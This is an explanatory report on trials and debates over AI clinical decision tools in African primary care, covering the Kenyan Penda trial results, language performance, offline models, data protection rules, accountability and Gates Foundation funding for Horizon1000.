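In this invented example, AI reduces failures by a fifth in each clinic, but the combined results make it look harmful because most patients whose clinicians had AI help came from the clinic with more failures. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this problem.

Something similar probably happened at Penda, where the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the comparison group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. Agweyu and colleagues did not publish failure rates for each clinic, so this explanation is unconfirmed. The adjustment also limits the influence of any one clinician with many patients and unusually many failures, which could have contributed.

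The adjusted ratio is the better estimate. The researchers used the same kind of adjustment throughout, so they did not add it just to make this one result look better. But the estimate changed direction after adjustment, so it depends heavily on the statistical model, which is a reason for caution.

The estimates favored AI in 14 of the 16 clinics. The statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average, so these 14 results are weaker evidence than 14 independent successes would be.

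### What the result means for 1,000 patients

The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, roughly the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.55 to 1.08. Because the interval includes 1, the trial did not show a difference.

The comparison group had about 20 failures per 1,000 patients, so its odds of failure were 20 ÷ 980, or 0.0204. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 0.55 gives 0.0112, which is about 11 failures per 1,000 patients. This table shows the same calculation for the other values.

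| Odds ratio | Failures per 1,000 patients | Change from 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (most favorable) | 11 | 9 fewer |
| 0.77 (best estimate) | 15 to 16 | 4 to 5 fewer |
| 1.08 (least favorable) | 22 | 2 more |

Agweyu and colleagues used a different model for their own conversion and got 5 fewer failures per 1,000, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. Both estimates are consistent with a useful benefit, no effect or a small harm.

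Nobody yet knows whether the tool prevents failures, but even a small benefit could be worthwhile. If there were 4 to 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, the tool would prevent one for roughly every 220 patients. The model cost 4 cents per patient in the trial, so each failure prevented would cost about $9 in model use.

### Notes, prescriptions, costs and safety

The written notes clearly improved. Family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and clinicians with AI had 74% higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for completeness.

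The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents this as better decision-making. That may be right, but the physicians were rating records, as in the 2025 error study, and the Nigerian results show that such ratings can be much more favorable than those of someone who has met the patient. The trial found little change in the specific decisions it examined.

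| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feverish patients correctly given, or not given, antibiotics | 46% | 42% | No |
| Malaria medicine prescribed without a positive test | 7 of 29 | 6 of 30 | No |
| New diagnoses of high blood pressure | 5.5% | 4.7% | No |
| Treatment started after that diagnosis | 23.5% | 17.4% | No |
| Malnutrition diagnosed in young children assessed for it | 36% | 38% | No |
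| Patients classed as at risk of type 2 diabetes | 54% | 50% | Yes, fewer with AI |
| Patients who died or went to hospital | 17 | 14 | No |

Some of these groups were small, so the trial could have missed real differences. The researchers suggest that fewer patients counted as at risk of diabetes because the AI had already identified some of them as having it. That explanation doesn't fit well with the number of diabetes diagnoses, which was 33 without AI and 32 with it. With so many comparisons, one clear difference could also be due to chance.

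Antibiotic spending was about 15 cents lower per patient in the AI group, while running the model cost 4 cents per patient, excluding software, equipment and support. Prescribing rates for feverish patients were similar across groups, so clinicians may have chosen cheaper antibiotics. The researchers did this analysis after seeing the main results.

The typical visit took 11 minutes in both groups, which eases the worry that the tool slows visits down. In the error study, visits took about a quarter longer with the tool, though the two studies may have measured time differently. Patients in both groups were equally satisfied.

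The trial recorded 33 serious events, including six deaths, and independent reviewers linked none of them to the AI. This is reassuring about common harms, but a trial of this size could easily miss a serious harm that affects one patient in 10,000.

### Were there too few failures to prevent?

The result was unclear probably mainly because most patients recover whatever the clinician does. About 98% of patients in each group had no treatment failure. The trial also excluded patients who needed emergency care, for whom a mistake is most dangerous.

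In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in about half of visits, but only about one visit in 50 in the trial led to a recognized failure. Most such errors evidently do no harm that a patient notices within two weeks.

Agweyu and colleagues write that failures were rarer than expected, but their own plan assumed a 2% rate without AI, which is what they found. What they overestimated was the effect. They designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. The usual formula shows how many patients a smaller effect requires, where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with AI:

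patients per group = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 in the formula corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. To detect a fall from 2% to 1.55%, which matches the best estimate, a trial would need about 13,500 patients per group, or 27,000 in total. Adding 50% for clustering raises the total to about 41,000, more than four times the size of the actual trial.

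Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author and PATH's chief AI officer, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people. That number is probably for a trial measuring hospitalizations and deaths, which are much rarer than treatment failures. The published paper estimates that more than 100,000 participants would be needed for such events.

### Other explanations

A 14-day follow-up is too short to capture some benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate, she listened to his chest, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert he would have gone home, and a phone call two weeks later might well have recorded no problem. But a longer trial would not necessarily have found more benefit. High blood pressure and diabetes do most of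 their damage over years, but the clinicians with AI were no better at diagnosing or treating them than those without it.

Penda audits its clinicians' work and gives them regular feedback, so a language model may have less to add there than in an ordinary public clinic. This is a plausible explanation, but only a partial one, because the error study found plenty of mistakes at Penda too. In Kano, where the original plans were often poor, the AI still helped little.

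The family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only about 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The physicians judged the clinician's response unjustified in 72% of cases, so better use of the alerts could plausibly have helped some patients. The error study used coaching to encourage clinicians to use the alerts, while the trial added no incentives or enforcement. Pressing clinicians to obey every alert would be risky because about 4% of the red alerts were unsafe or inappropriate, and the earlier safety evaluation by Agweyu and colleagues found that clinicians often adopted harmful advice.

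Clinicians in the two groups worked side by side and could share what they learned, which may have made the groups more alike. The comparison group had probably also used AI Consult before the trial, because Penda had introduced the first version more than a year earlier and the error study ended four days before the trial began. If these clinicians remembered what they had learned from the tool, the trial measured the benefit of continuing to use AI, not the full benefit of introducing it.

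The data could also mean that the tool improves notes but does nothing for patients. The Nigerian study makes this more believable because there, too, the improvement was larger when judged from written records than when measured by laboratory tests or judged by on-site physicians. The Kenyan trial does make a large benefit unlikely. It was designed to detect a halving of failures, and an effect of that size lies just outside the interval from the main analysis.

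AI Consult probably had little or no effect on short-term outcomes in the clinics studied, where few patients were at risk of a bad outcome. In the University of Birmingham's announcement, Mateen called the findings "reassuring but also sobering".

### What a stronger model could change

The trial used GPT-4o, and much stronger models have since replaced it. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for a particular time rather than a lasting measure of what AI can do.

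A newer model could give better advice. It might flag dangers that GPT-4o missed. The review of red alerts could not measure those misses because it covered only alerts that appeared. A newer model might also make fewer suggestions like those in Kano that moved plans in the wrong direction. Clinicians might follow more of the advice if they found more of it useful; Njeri said she found it helpful about half the time.

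But a model can't comment on a symptom nobody asked about, make a clinician act on an alert, or supply a medicine the clinic doesn't have. There are also few failures to prevent, because most patients recover anyway. In clinics like Penda's, even a perfect tool could prevent at most 20 failures per 1,000 patients, and some of those are probably unavoidable.

If a stronger model had a large effect, a trial could also detect it more easily. A trial the size of Penda's had a good chance of detecting a halving of failures, so it would be worth repeating with a current model. Until someone does that, higher scores on medical tests suggest that newer models would give better advice, but they don't show that patients would be healthier as a result.

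Stronger models may also help in ways that neither study examined. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician who was not involved in the trial, told Michigan Public that he was most excited about access to care. AI could talk to patients directly, or draft notes so that clinicians have time for more patients. These uses are closer to what Gates described at the launch of Horizon1000, and they need their own trials.

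### Evaluations under way

Horizon1000 had no publicly known evaluation plan by early December 2026. The largest related effort is Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH), a fund backed by the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and the Novo Nordisk Foundation. J-PAL, a research network known for randomized trials, runs it with the African Population and Health Research Center. HIFA's *Apply Now* put EVAH's budget at $60 million, more than the original commitment to Horizon1000. According to J-PAL's *Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH) initiative*, the first call for proposals closed on April 1, 2026 and covered decision support tools ready for use by frontline health workers in Africa and Asia.

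EVAH's *Research Projects* lists the evaluations it chose. Several are in Africa:

- In Ethiopia, researchers will study an AI tool built into an electronic medical record across a range of primary care facilities.
- In Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Nigeria, a project will evaluate language model support in pharmacies, where many people go first when they are ill.
- In Malawi, a cluster-randomized trial will compare a digital health record with and without AI for children with pneumonia.
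- In Uganda, a project without random assignment will examine whether AI helps health facilities use antibiotics properly.

The Ethiopian study is a crossover trial, in which each group works with the tool for one period and without it for another. If whole clinics switch, each clinic is compared with itself, which avoids the uneven spread of patients that complicated the Kenyan result. The weakness is that staff may remember what they learned from the tool after losing access to it.

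There is no sign that the EVAH fund is evaluating Horizon1000. None of the listed projects mentions the program, and the country menu in EVAH's search omits Rwanda, though the menu is incomplete, since it also omits Tanzania.

In related research in Rwanda, PATH began its "silent" trial with community health workers in July 2025. A phone records the conversation with the patient, software transcribes it, and a language model suggests a diagnosis and whether to refer the patient. Experts judge the suggestions afterwards. PATH hoped to start a full trial, in which the advice could affect care, by the end of 2025. The Rwandan pilot of OpenEvidence described by Resolve to Save Lives collects clinicians' opinions of its answers, which can help improve the product but don't measure whether patients benefit.

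Horizon1000 is one of the few programs large enough to provide a clearer answer. If 50 Rwandan clinics each had 5,000 visits a year, the total would be 250,000, about six times the 41,000 patients needed to detect the effect that the Kenyan trial suggests. Randomizing whole clinics would require more patients than randomizing clinicians, but the government could do it simply by drawing lots to decide which clinics get the tools first. Phoning so many patients would be expensive, so researchers would probably have to rely on return visits and referrals in the digital records.

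A smaller evaluation could track something more common than treatment failure, such as antibiotic use. Rwanda has already had a controlled trial of this kind, which tested a tool that uses a fixed algorithm to guide the treatment of sick children (*Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing*). EVAH plans no further calls for proposals, so either kind of study would probably need separate funding. The comparison would also be much harder to set up once all the clinics had the tools.

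## 2026: disputes over infrastructure, language, patient data and dependence

The Kenyan and Nigerian studies took place in clinics that already had electricity, computers and a record system. Many clinics that Horizon1000 might reach lack at least one of these. Skeptics have asked whether the tools will work in such places and in patients' languages, where the records will go, and who will later bear the costs and the blame.

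### Clinics without power or a connection

Peter Sands warned in Davos that many African primary care facilities have no internet and some have no power. He called these "very basic problems" that had to be fixed before AI could spread, although his organization, the Global Fund, is a large user of AI. According to Cullinan, Sands also said that developing tools is easier than finding people who can use them.

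Software that takes over paperwork helps most in clinics held back by paperwork. In TechTrendsKE's *The Gates Foundation Brings OpenAI Into African Health Systems*, George Kamau argued that power cuts, poor connections, missing supplies and staff transfers also interrupt care, and that software does not fix those problems. If staff go back to paper whenever the connection drops, they also have to maintain two sets of records.

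In 2023, WHO, the World Bank and two energy agencies estimated that half of the health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa had unreliable power and that more than one in ten had none. Among the four countries Gates named, World Bank figures for the general population show that nearly nine in ten South Africans had electricity in 2023, compared with about three-quarters of Kenyans and roughly six in ten Nigerians and Rwandans. These figures don't show how many clinics could run the tools, because a clinic may have solar panels where the homes around it have no power. The partners have not named the clinics, so a better estimate is impossible.

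The Gates Foundation accepts part of the criticism. Its joint statement from September 2026, *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, says that connectivity, electricity and cheap devices "must also be addressed" if AI is to reach everyone. Wide internet coverage makes Rwanda an easier place to start than most countries, but that coverage doesn't help rural clinics in Nigeria.

### What a model loses offline

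A clinic could also do without the connection. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which its developer sets during training. With an online model, those numbers stay on a company's servers and the clinic sends text back and forth. With an offline model, a computer in the clinic holds the numbers and does all the calculation, so the model has to fit in that computer's memory:

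memory needed = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which is more than many laptops can spare. Rounding the parameters more coarsely, called quantization, can cut this to half a byte each, or 4 gigabytes, but a model with 120 billion parameters would still need 60 gigabytes. An offline clinic therefore usually gets a small model, which contains less knowledge than a large one. The clinic still needs electricity and someone to install updates, and nobody elsewhere can check the model's answers until the computer next connects.

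Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, compared five small models running on local hardware with one large Google model accessed over the internet. They wrote 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and in Hausa, the main language of northern Nigeria. Some questions described an emergency, and others invited a dangerous answer, such as one asking whether a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months can stop a six-month treatment. Two Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian guidelines, from 2 for a correct answer to −1 for a harmful one.

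| Average score | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Five small local models | 1.57 | −0.03 |
| Best of the small models in Hausa | 1.83 | 0.67 |
| Large online model | 2.00 | 1.75 |

The small models were weaker but usable in English, while most of them were useless or dangerous in Hausa. The share of harmful answers rose from 5% in English to between 25% and 38% in Hausa, depending on how the raters treated unintelligible text. One model answered a sizable minority of the Hausa questions in Swahili, an unrelated East African language. Two models with extra medical training did no better than the general ones.

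The study covers only 128 answers, and most of the small models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. The researchers also excluded some requests to the online model that returned a service error, so its score doesn't count cases in which a nurse would have had no answer. Even so, the gap in Hausa is too large to ignore. Oladimeji and colleagues recommend against relying on a smaller model for clinical guidance in any language in which it hasn't passed a test.

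Extra training can help small models if it includes the right languages. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on medical material in 12 languages and improved their performance by nearly 40% on average. Performance more than tripled in some languages with little training text, where it had started very low. The Nigerian organization HelpMum reported a smaller gain in *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues, 2026). HelpMum trained a model on more than 36,000 questions and answers about maternal health, and two Nigerian physicians rated the trained model's answers 4.9% higher than the original model's.

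### Hammers looking for nails

Sands also complained in Davos that some AI enthusiasts were like people with hammers "looking for nails." He wanted people to start from problems that needed solutions. His criticism fits Horizon1000, whose partners set the number of clinics before they chose the tools. Rwanda has at least drawn up its own list of problems, including malaria, paperwork and medicine shortages.

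Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, provide some evidence of what health workers want to know. They asked 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts to record questions about typical patients, and received 7,143 over three weeks. The subjects of the questions are more informative than the total, which proves little about demand because each worker had been asked for at least 60. Nurses accepted 5,609 of the questions and sorted them into 18 categories. The largest was "other," with 1,613 questions, ahead of malaria with 1,133 and the health of mothers and newborns with 802.

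This suggests that many questions fall outside the standard subjects. Rwanda's phone app for community health workers follows a fixed decision tree, which may handle unusual cases badly, according to *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025). A language model could help with those cases if its answers are good enough.

### Why models do worse in some languages

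The people who live farthest from a doctor often speak the languages that AI handles worst. Yang and colleagues warn that language models could therefore widen health inequalities among the people who could benefit most from this technology.

Language models learn from examples, most of which are in English. More than 92% of the training text for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, came from English sources. A model can apply some of what it learned about malaria in English to a language with little medical writing in its training data. But it has learned from fewer examples of that language's medical terms and of how its speakers describe symptoms.

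Models also process text as tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list. A common English word is often a single token, while a word in a less common language may break into several. In the Rwandan study, an average response took 905 tokens in English and 1,173 in Kinyarwanda, although the number of words was similar. Companies charge by the token, so the average response cost 0.35 cents in English and 0.44 cents in Kinyarwanda. That is about 26% more, but the difference is less than a tenth of a cent per response.

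Yang and colleagues gave 56 models medical questions, many of them from exams, in 12 languages. Nearly all the models did markedly worse in Swahili, Yoruba, Zulu and Wolof than in the questions' original language. Swahili is widely spoken in Kenya, Yoruba in Nigeria and Zulu in South Africa. Part of the gap may come from the translations, which were done by software, although medical experts checked a sample.

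AI performance also varies widely among African languages. In the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Kinyarwanda, Swahili, Zulu and Amharic as in English. Results were weakest in Wolof. Sorting texts is much easier than giving medical advice, however, and the models did worse at translating into African languages, so a model may understand a patient better than it can reply in the patient's language.

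### What the Rwandan test found

The most relevant test for Horizon1000 uses the questions from Rwandan community health workers. Rutunda and colleagues had five models answer them and paid 14 general practitioners and six senior nurses to write answers. Six senior doctors then scored the answers to 506 questions, 401 in English and 105 in Kinyarwanda. They rated the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 points, including accuracy, missing information, possible harm and fit with local conditions.

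In English, Gemini-2 averaged 4.56 and GPT-4o 4.53. In Kinyarwanda, four of the five models scored an average of 0.15 points lower, and the fifth, the medical model Meditron-70B, produced nothing usable. The drop is small compared with Gemini-2's average lead of 0.83 points over the general practitioners. All four usable models outscored the local clinicians in Kinyarwanda.

The comparison probably makes the models look better than they should. The clinicians wrote short answers, which scored well for leaving out irrelevant material but badly for omitting important information. A doctor on the phone could have answered a follow-up question. The Borgen Project reports that the Gates Foundation funded the study, but this is less of a concern because outside doctors scored the answers.

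The test also used unusually clean text. The health workers were trained to describe cases fully and told to record in a quiet place. Speech recognition software transcribed the recordings, then linguists listened to them and corrected the transcripts before any model received the questions. The small loss in Kinyarwanda therefore shows how models handle accurate written Kinyarwanda, and is weak evidence of how well software understands speech.

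That leaves open the question Gates raised in July 2026, whether local language recognition is "as good as it needs to be." Speech recognition errors can change the treatment. If a patient says she has coughed for three weeks and the software transcribes "three days," the model may advise rest when she needs a tuberculosis test. A better model can't correct this error if it receives only the transcript.

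Translation from Kinyarwanda looks less worrying. Linguists left about 96% of GPT-4o's English translations of the questions unchanged, compared with 21% of those from an older Rwandan tool. But Rwanda is an easy case because nearly everyone speaks Kinyarwanda. Nigeria has hundreds of languages, and good results in Kinyarwanda are not evidence of how well GPT-4o translates most of them.

In September 2026 the Gates Foundation announced a coalition to improve AI in neglected languages. *Bill Gates pushes for 'smart use' of AI* (Pollard, 2026) reports that it has 60 partners, including the OpenAI Foundation. Mark Suzman, the Gates Foundation's chief executive, said the work would be worth doing "even if AI was frozen right now," because existing tools could use the data. The coalition aims to reach an estimated 3.4 billion people within five years, but Horizon1000 is due to reach its clinics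 by 2028, so some clinics may get their tools before the tools can handle their patients' languages.

### One patient's record

Devex's *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit* reported that French president Emmanuel Macron warned countries at the February 2026 summit against becoming mere "data mines" for foreign companies. Research ICT Africa's *Architecting African linguistic sovereignty* makes a similar complaint about language technology, where outsiders have often controlled the research and taken the data. For Horizon1000, the worry would be that African clinics supply records and corrections that a US company uses to improve its product, then later have to pay for that product.

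PATH's separate "silent" trial in Rwanda, reported by Menon and colleagues, shows one way a record can reach an OpenAI model. The process might start when a woman in Musanze district asks a community health worker about a cough.

1. The health worker explains the study, and the woman signs a consent form in Kinyarwanda. If she refuses, she gets the same care.
2. A phone records the whole visit and uploads it to a central server.
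3. Software transcribes the recording and translates it into English.
4. The research team removes anything that could identify her.
5. GPT-4 receives the English text and returns a referral decision, five possible diagnoses and a plan.

A working tool would have to return advice within seconds, so nobody would have time to check that step 4 had removed every name. Translation happens earlier, at step 3, so if the translation software ran abroad, the patient's identity could leave Rwanda before her name was removed.

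Kenya's 2019 Data Protection Act and Rwanda's 2021 law on personal data and privacy both treat health information as sensitive. This table outlines the main rules.

| Step | Rwanda | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the visit | The clinic needs consent or another legal ground, such as providing care | Similar, and only a health care provider or someone bound to secrecy may handle the data |
| Storing the record | In Rwanda, unless the regulator has authorized storage abroad | Under a 2021 regulation, health care data needs a server or at least a copy in Kenya |
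| Sending it to a model abroad | The regulator's permission, the patient's consent or another listed ground | The patient's consent and confirmation of proper safeguards |
| After a data breach | The clinic tells the regulator within 48 hours | The clinic tells the regulator within 72 hours |

Kenya's consent rule could be hard to apply in a busy clinic. A patient who feels ill and has waited for hours may sign whatever she is given, and consent means little if refusing would leave her without care. An alternative is to remove identities from the data, since data protection law generally doesn't cover information that nobody can trace to a person. That may take more than leaving out the name, because neighbors can recognize someone from an age, a village and a rare illness.

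In December 2025, Kenya's High Court suspended the data-sharing part of a new health agreement with the United States after a consumer group challenged it. The order was temporary, pending a full hearing, and later rulings may have changed its effect. The agreement is between governments and doesn't cover OpenAI, but the case shows that a court can block a program's access to data even when a minister supports the program.

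No data terms for Horizon1000 were publicly known by early December 2026. The most important would cover where the models run, how long OpenAI keeps the text, and whether it may train on patients' records or clinicians' corrections. OpenAI's standard business terms have barred training on customers' data without their consent, but a health program could have different terms, and Rwanda itself wants models trained on its data. Who would own those models is a harder question.

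Publishing such terms is feasible. Rutunda and colleagues gave their full set of questions to the Rwanda Biomedical Centre, a government agency, which keeps it in a secure system. Researchers who want access must show that Rwandans will get fair value in return.

### When the money or the model runs out

Kamau's strongest argument is that any failure of Horizon1000 is likely to be gradual, with tools falling out of use once donors stop paying. In earlier digital health programs, licenses expired, equipment failed and ministries faced bills they hadn't planned for. AI could make these problems worse because it needs constant updates and usually runs on a company's servers.

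The price of the model may be the smaller risk. At the Kenyan trial's 4 cents per patient, 1,000 clinics with 25,000 visits a year each would pay a total of $1 million a year. If the supplier doubled its price, the program would have trouble but would probably survive.

Penda's design shows that a clinic can swap one model for another fairly easily, but evidence that the old model is safe doesn't apply to the new one. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) stress in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* that good results from one model don't certify others. If OpenAI retired a model that a health ministry had tested, the ministry would need to test the replacement, possibly on the company's schedule.

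Governments could reduce this dependence with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy, and patient records could stay in the country if the model ran on servers there. The loss in quality may be modest. Across the 12 languages Yang and colleagues tested, the best closed model answered 77.3% of questions correctly, and the best open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, answered 74.7%.

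A model that size needs a data center and people to run it, and clinics would need a connection to reach it. Rwanda has some of the skills to do this. The Kigali company Digital Umuganda ran the open Meditron model for the Rwandan study, though on computers rented from Google. A national service would suit Rwanda better than it would suit a clinic with no internet. The choice of model also matters, because Meditron failed in Kinyarwanda.

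### Who answers for a mistake

The partners have not said publicly who would be responsible if a tool contributed to a patient's death. They describe AI as support for health workers, which leaves the decision, and presumably most of the blame, with the nurse. One argument for this is that the nurse can examine the patient and reject the advice. But the health workers in Kano followed good suggestions only slightly more often than bad ones, which suggests that nurses may not be able to spot a tool's mistakes.

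A child who can no longer drink is showing a danger sign. If a tool advises a nurse to send that child home and the child dies, the model may have been wrong, the software company may have left the national guideline out of the model's instructions, or the nurse may not have recorded the sign. An investigator would need the notes, the instructions, the exact version of the model and its answer to determine the cause. A clinic that keeps only the final record could not provide them all. If patients use a free health adviser at home, as Gates wants, there may be no nurse to hold responsible.

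A bioethics fellow at Harvard Medical School, writing in support of Horizon1000 on allAfrica, called for "clear lines of responsibility when things go wrong." The fellow said the tools should give reasons for their output in Kinyarwanda. A small national group in the health ministry should vet the tools and monitor their use, the fellow wrote, with advice from data scientists, ethicists, community health workers and patients. The fellow also suggested judging the program by whether the first clinics are in the districts with the greatest need or just those with the best connections.

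Having doctors do all the monitoring would be expensive. Rutunda and colleagues paid senior doctors $9.17 for each assessment. They calculated that even at a tenth of that price, checking one answer per working day for each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers would cost over $13 million a year. That is more than a quarter of the Horizon1000 commitment. Checking a random one in 100 of those answers at the full price would cost about $1.4 million a year, but would miss most mistakes.

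Using AI to check AI is much cheaper, but it isn't yet good enough. The most expensive model that Williams and colleagues tried cost about 12 cents an answer. They compared five models with six clinicians as judges of answers to Rwandan health workers' questions. The best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, matched the clinicians on only four of 11 points. GPT-5 scored the answers too harshly and Gemini 2.5 Pro too leniently. For three of the models, the gap from the clinicians' scores was clearly wider when the answers were in Kinyarwanda.

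All five also failed to detect any demographic bias, such as unfair treatment by sex or age, in about 3,000 answers, although the clinicians reported some. The models had simple instructions without Rwandan guidelines, so better instructions might narrow the gap. For now, automatic checks could help doctors choose which answers to review but can't replace their review.

### A testing ground?

The supportive article on allAfrica called Rwanda "ground zero" for one of the most ambitious experiments in ethical AI. A critic could use the same words to argue that a US company is testing its product on people with little choice of care. That criticism has some basis, because Horizon1000 set a target of 1,000 clinics before anyone had shown that such tools improve patients' health.

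A proper experiment would protect patients better than a rollout without one. Menon and colleagues, for example, had approval from Rwanda's national ethics committee, asked for written consent and kept the model's advice away from patients. The Gates Foundation partly addressed this concern in *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led Research to Guide the Use of AI* (2026), which announced the EVAH fund for locally led evaluations, though these apparently don't include Horizon1000.

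There are serious arguments against waiting. Gates argues that Africa's health workers are the most overloaded in the world and should get AI from the start. Poor care contributes to about 1.2 million deaths a year in Africa. If AI could prevent 1% of them, each year of delay would mean 12,000 more deaths. But this calculation assumes that the tools work and reach every clinic, and the 2026 trials did not establish that they work. If a tool turned out to be harmful, delaying it would prevent deaths.

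Some clinics will have to wait in any case, so the partners could draw lots for the order in which clinics join and test the program without slowing it down.

In the Gates Foundation's *Principles guiding our work with AI* (2026), Suzman concedes much of the critics' case, writing that the data, infrastructure and money behind AI are concentrated in a handful of wealthy countries. The remedies he proposes include listening to communities, building local capacity and letting governments set their own priorities. The statement is dated October 23, 2026, but the foundation was already listing one with the same title in June, so it may have revised or reposted the text in October. The foundation's earlier *Harnessing AI to improve the lives and well-being of vulnerable communities* lists six principles, including privacy and security, fair access and transparency.

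Few critics would object to any of these. A team led by Jude Kong argues in the Geneva Graduate Institute's *Who Governs AI in Global Health?* (2026) that the difficulty in Africa and similar regions is putting principles into practice, not defining them. Horizon1000's partners could start by publishing the data terms and naming who is responsible for errors, neither of which requires better technology.

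## September to December 2026: the $1 billion commitment and the gap left by aid cuts

On September 15, 2026, the Gates Foundation announced that it would spend at least $1 billion over two years on AI for health, education and farming, 20 times the Horizon1000 commitment. Mark Suzman, its chief executive, expects the figure to grow. But he said that making care more efficient with AI can't make up for the billions governments have cut from global health, according to Bishop (2026), in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*.

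### What the money is for

*Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B* (Pollard, 2026) reports how the foundation plans to divide the money and gives examples of the tools.

| Area | Approximate amount | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Health | $400 million | A tool that checks clinicians' reports for symptoms they overlooked |
| Education | $400 million | A tool that helps teachers rework lessons around what a class understood least |
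| Farming | $100 million | An app that advises on weather, pests and fertilizer |
| Language data | $100 million | Datasets in the languages of neglected communities |

The first three areas match the "three big scenarios" Gates described in Davos in January, which Jerving listed as virtual doctors, tutors and farm advisers.

Clinics will get only part of the health money. Faizal (2026) wrote in *Gates Foundation allocates $1b for equitable AI* that the 40% for health also covers developing new medicines and vaccines. A clinic tool could reach patients within months, rather than the years a new vaccine usually takes.

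The foundation still funds conventional aid alongside AI. Its 2026 budget is about $9 billion, so $500 million a year for AI is roughly 6% of its spending. Pharmaceutical Technology reported that the foundation also pledged $912 million over three years to the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. That averages $304 million a year, compared with $200 million a year for all the foundation's AI work in health.

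### Is Horizon1000 part of the $1 billion?

Pollard discussed Horizon1000 in the same article but did not say whether the $1 billion includes it. It could, because the two periods overlap. Even if the foundation paid the entire $50 million within the two years, Horizon1000 would account for only an eighth of the health money.

The larger uncertainty is how much of the $1 billion is new. The foundation used the phrase "plans to spend" in its press release, republished by allAfrica as *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026), and this could include programs it had already announced. If so, AI funding would increase by less than $1 billion.

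According to Pollard's report, Suzman said that the pilot would soon include other African countries, which implies that it had not yet expanded beyond Rwanda in mid-September. Pollard described the program's purpose there as training health workers, which OpenAI and Gates had barely mentioned at the launch. A focus on training would fit Penda's experience with coaching.

### The Goalkeepers argument

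The Gates Foundation announced the money along with its annual report on global development, the *Goalkeepers 2026 Report* (2026). The report argues that AI could narrow or widen the gap between rich and poor, depending on what governments, companies and funders choose now.

Gates repeats his July argument that the profit motive would keep AI in rich countries, and now calls this a market failure. Someone has to pay for tools that suit a nurse in a rural clinic, just as donors have paid for research on diseases that mainly affect the poor.

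The press release, which Daily FT printed as *Gates Foundation commits $1 b to deliver equitable AI that improves health* (2026), sets out three remedies. Tools should work in every language people speak. Developers should build them with local data and expertise, and let countries and communities decide how to manage and protect the data. Funders should invest in people and access.

The evidence for unequal access is fairly good but mixed. The report cites the dominance of English in early language models' training data. But most models in the Rwandan test did almost as well in Kinyarwanda as in English, while the small offline models did far worse in Hausa. The market has evidently served some African languages better than Gates's argument implies, at least for people who can get online.

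The evidence that AI improves health care is weaker. Gates's essay in the report opens with Gaudence Ngendahayo, the community health worker he met in Rwanda. He writes that a phone "could" help her recognize a dangerous pattern, decide when to refer a patient and foresee which medicines will run out, but these are hopes for future tools rather than results from tools she uses.

Rinaldi (2026), in *Bill Gates scommette un miliardo di dollari sull'IA*, reported that, according to the foundation, a tool had raised the accuracy of diagnoses in Kenyan clinics by 16%. The tool is almost certainly AI Consult, but the 16% was a relative reduction in diagnostic errors, which fell from about 34.5 to 29 per 100 visits. Visits without a diagnostic error rose from about 65.5 to 71 per 100, an increase of about 8%. The later trial found no clear benefit to patients.

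The foundation also argues in *Five things to know about how AI can benefit everyone* (2026) that decisions in the next 12 to 18 months could determine who benefits from AI. That would put the deadline between September 2027 and March 2028. This is a judgment about the speed of the industry, with no obvious way to test it. Acting that quickly also conflicts with the need for evidence. The Kenyan trial took about 14 months from its first patient to its published result, so a funder who waited for another like it would use up most of that time.

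In an August blog post, Gates acknowledged a "potential bias" because he still has financial ties to the technology industry, but he maintains that profit does not drive his views. He has promised nearly all of his remaining wealth to the foundation.

### Anthropic, Amazon and the OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI is no longer the foundation's largest AI partner. Rinaldi reported that a $200 million partnership with Anthropic followed a few months after the launch of Horizon1000. The automated news site tokenfeed, in *anthropic and gates foundation commit 200m to fix problems humans made*, described it as four years of grants, credits for using Claude and technical support. That would average $50 million a year, about three times Horizon1000's average if Horizon1000's money lasts three years. The work includes speeding up vaccine development and improving Claude's information on local crops, so some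 of the money is for work outside health and much of it will not go to clinics.

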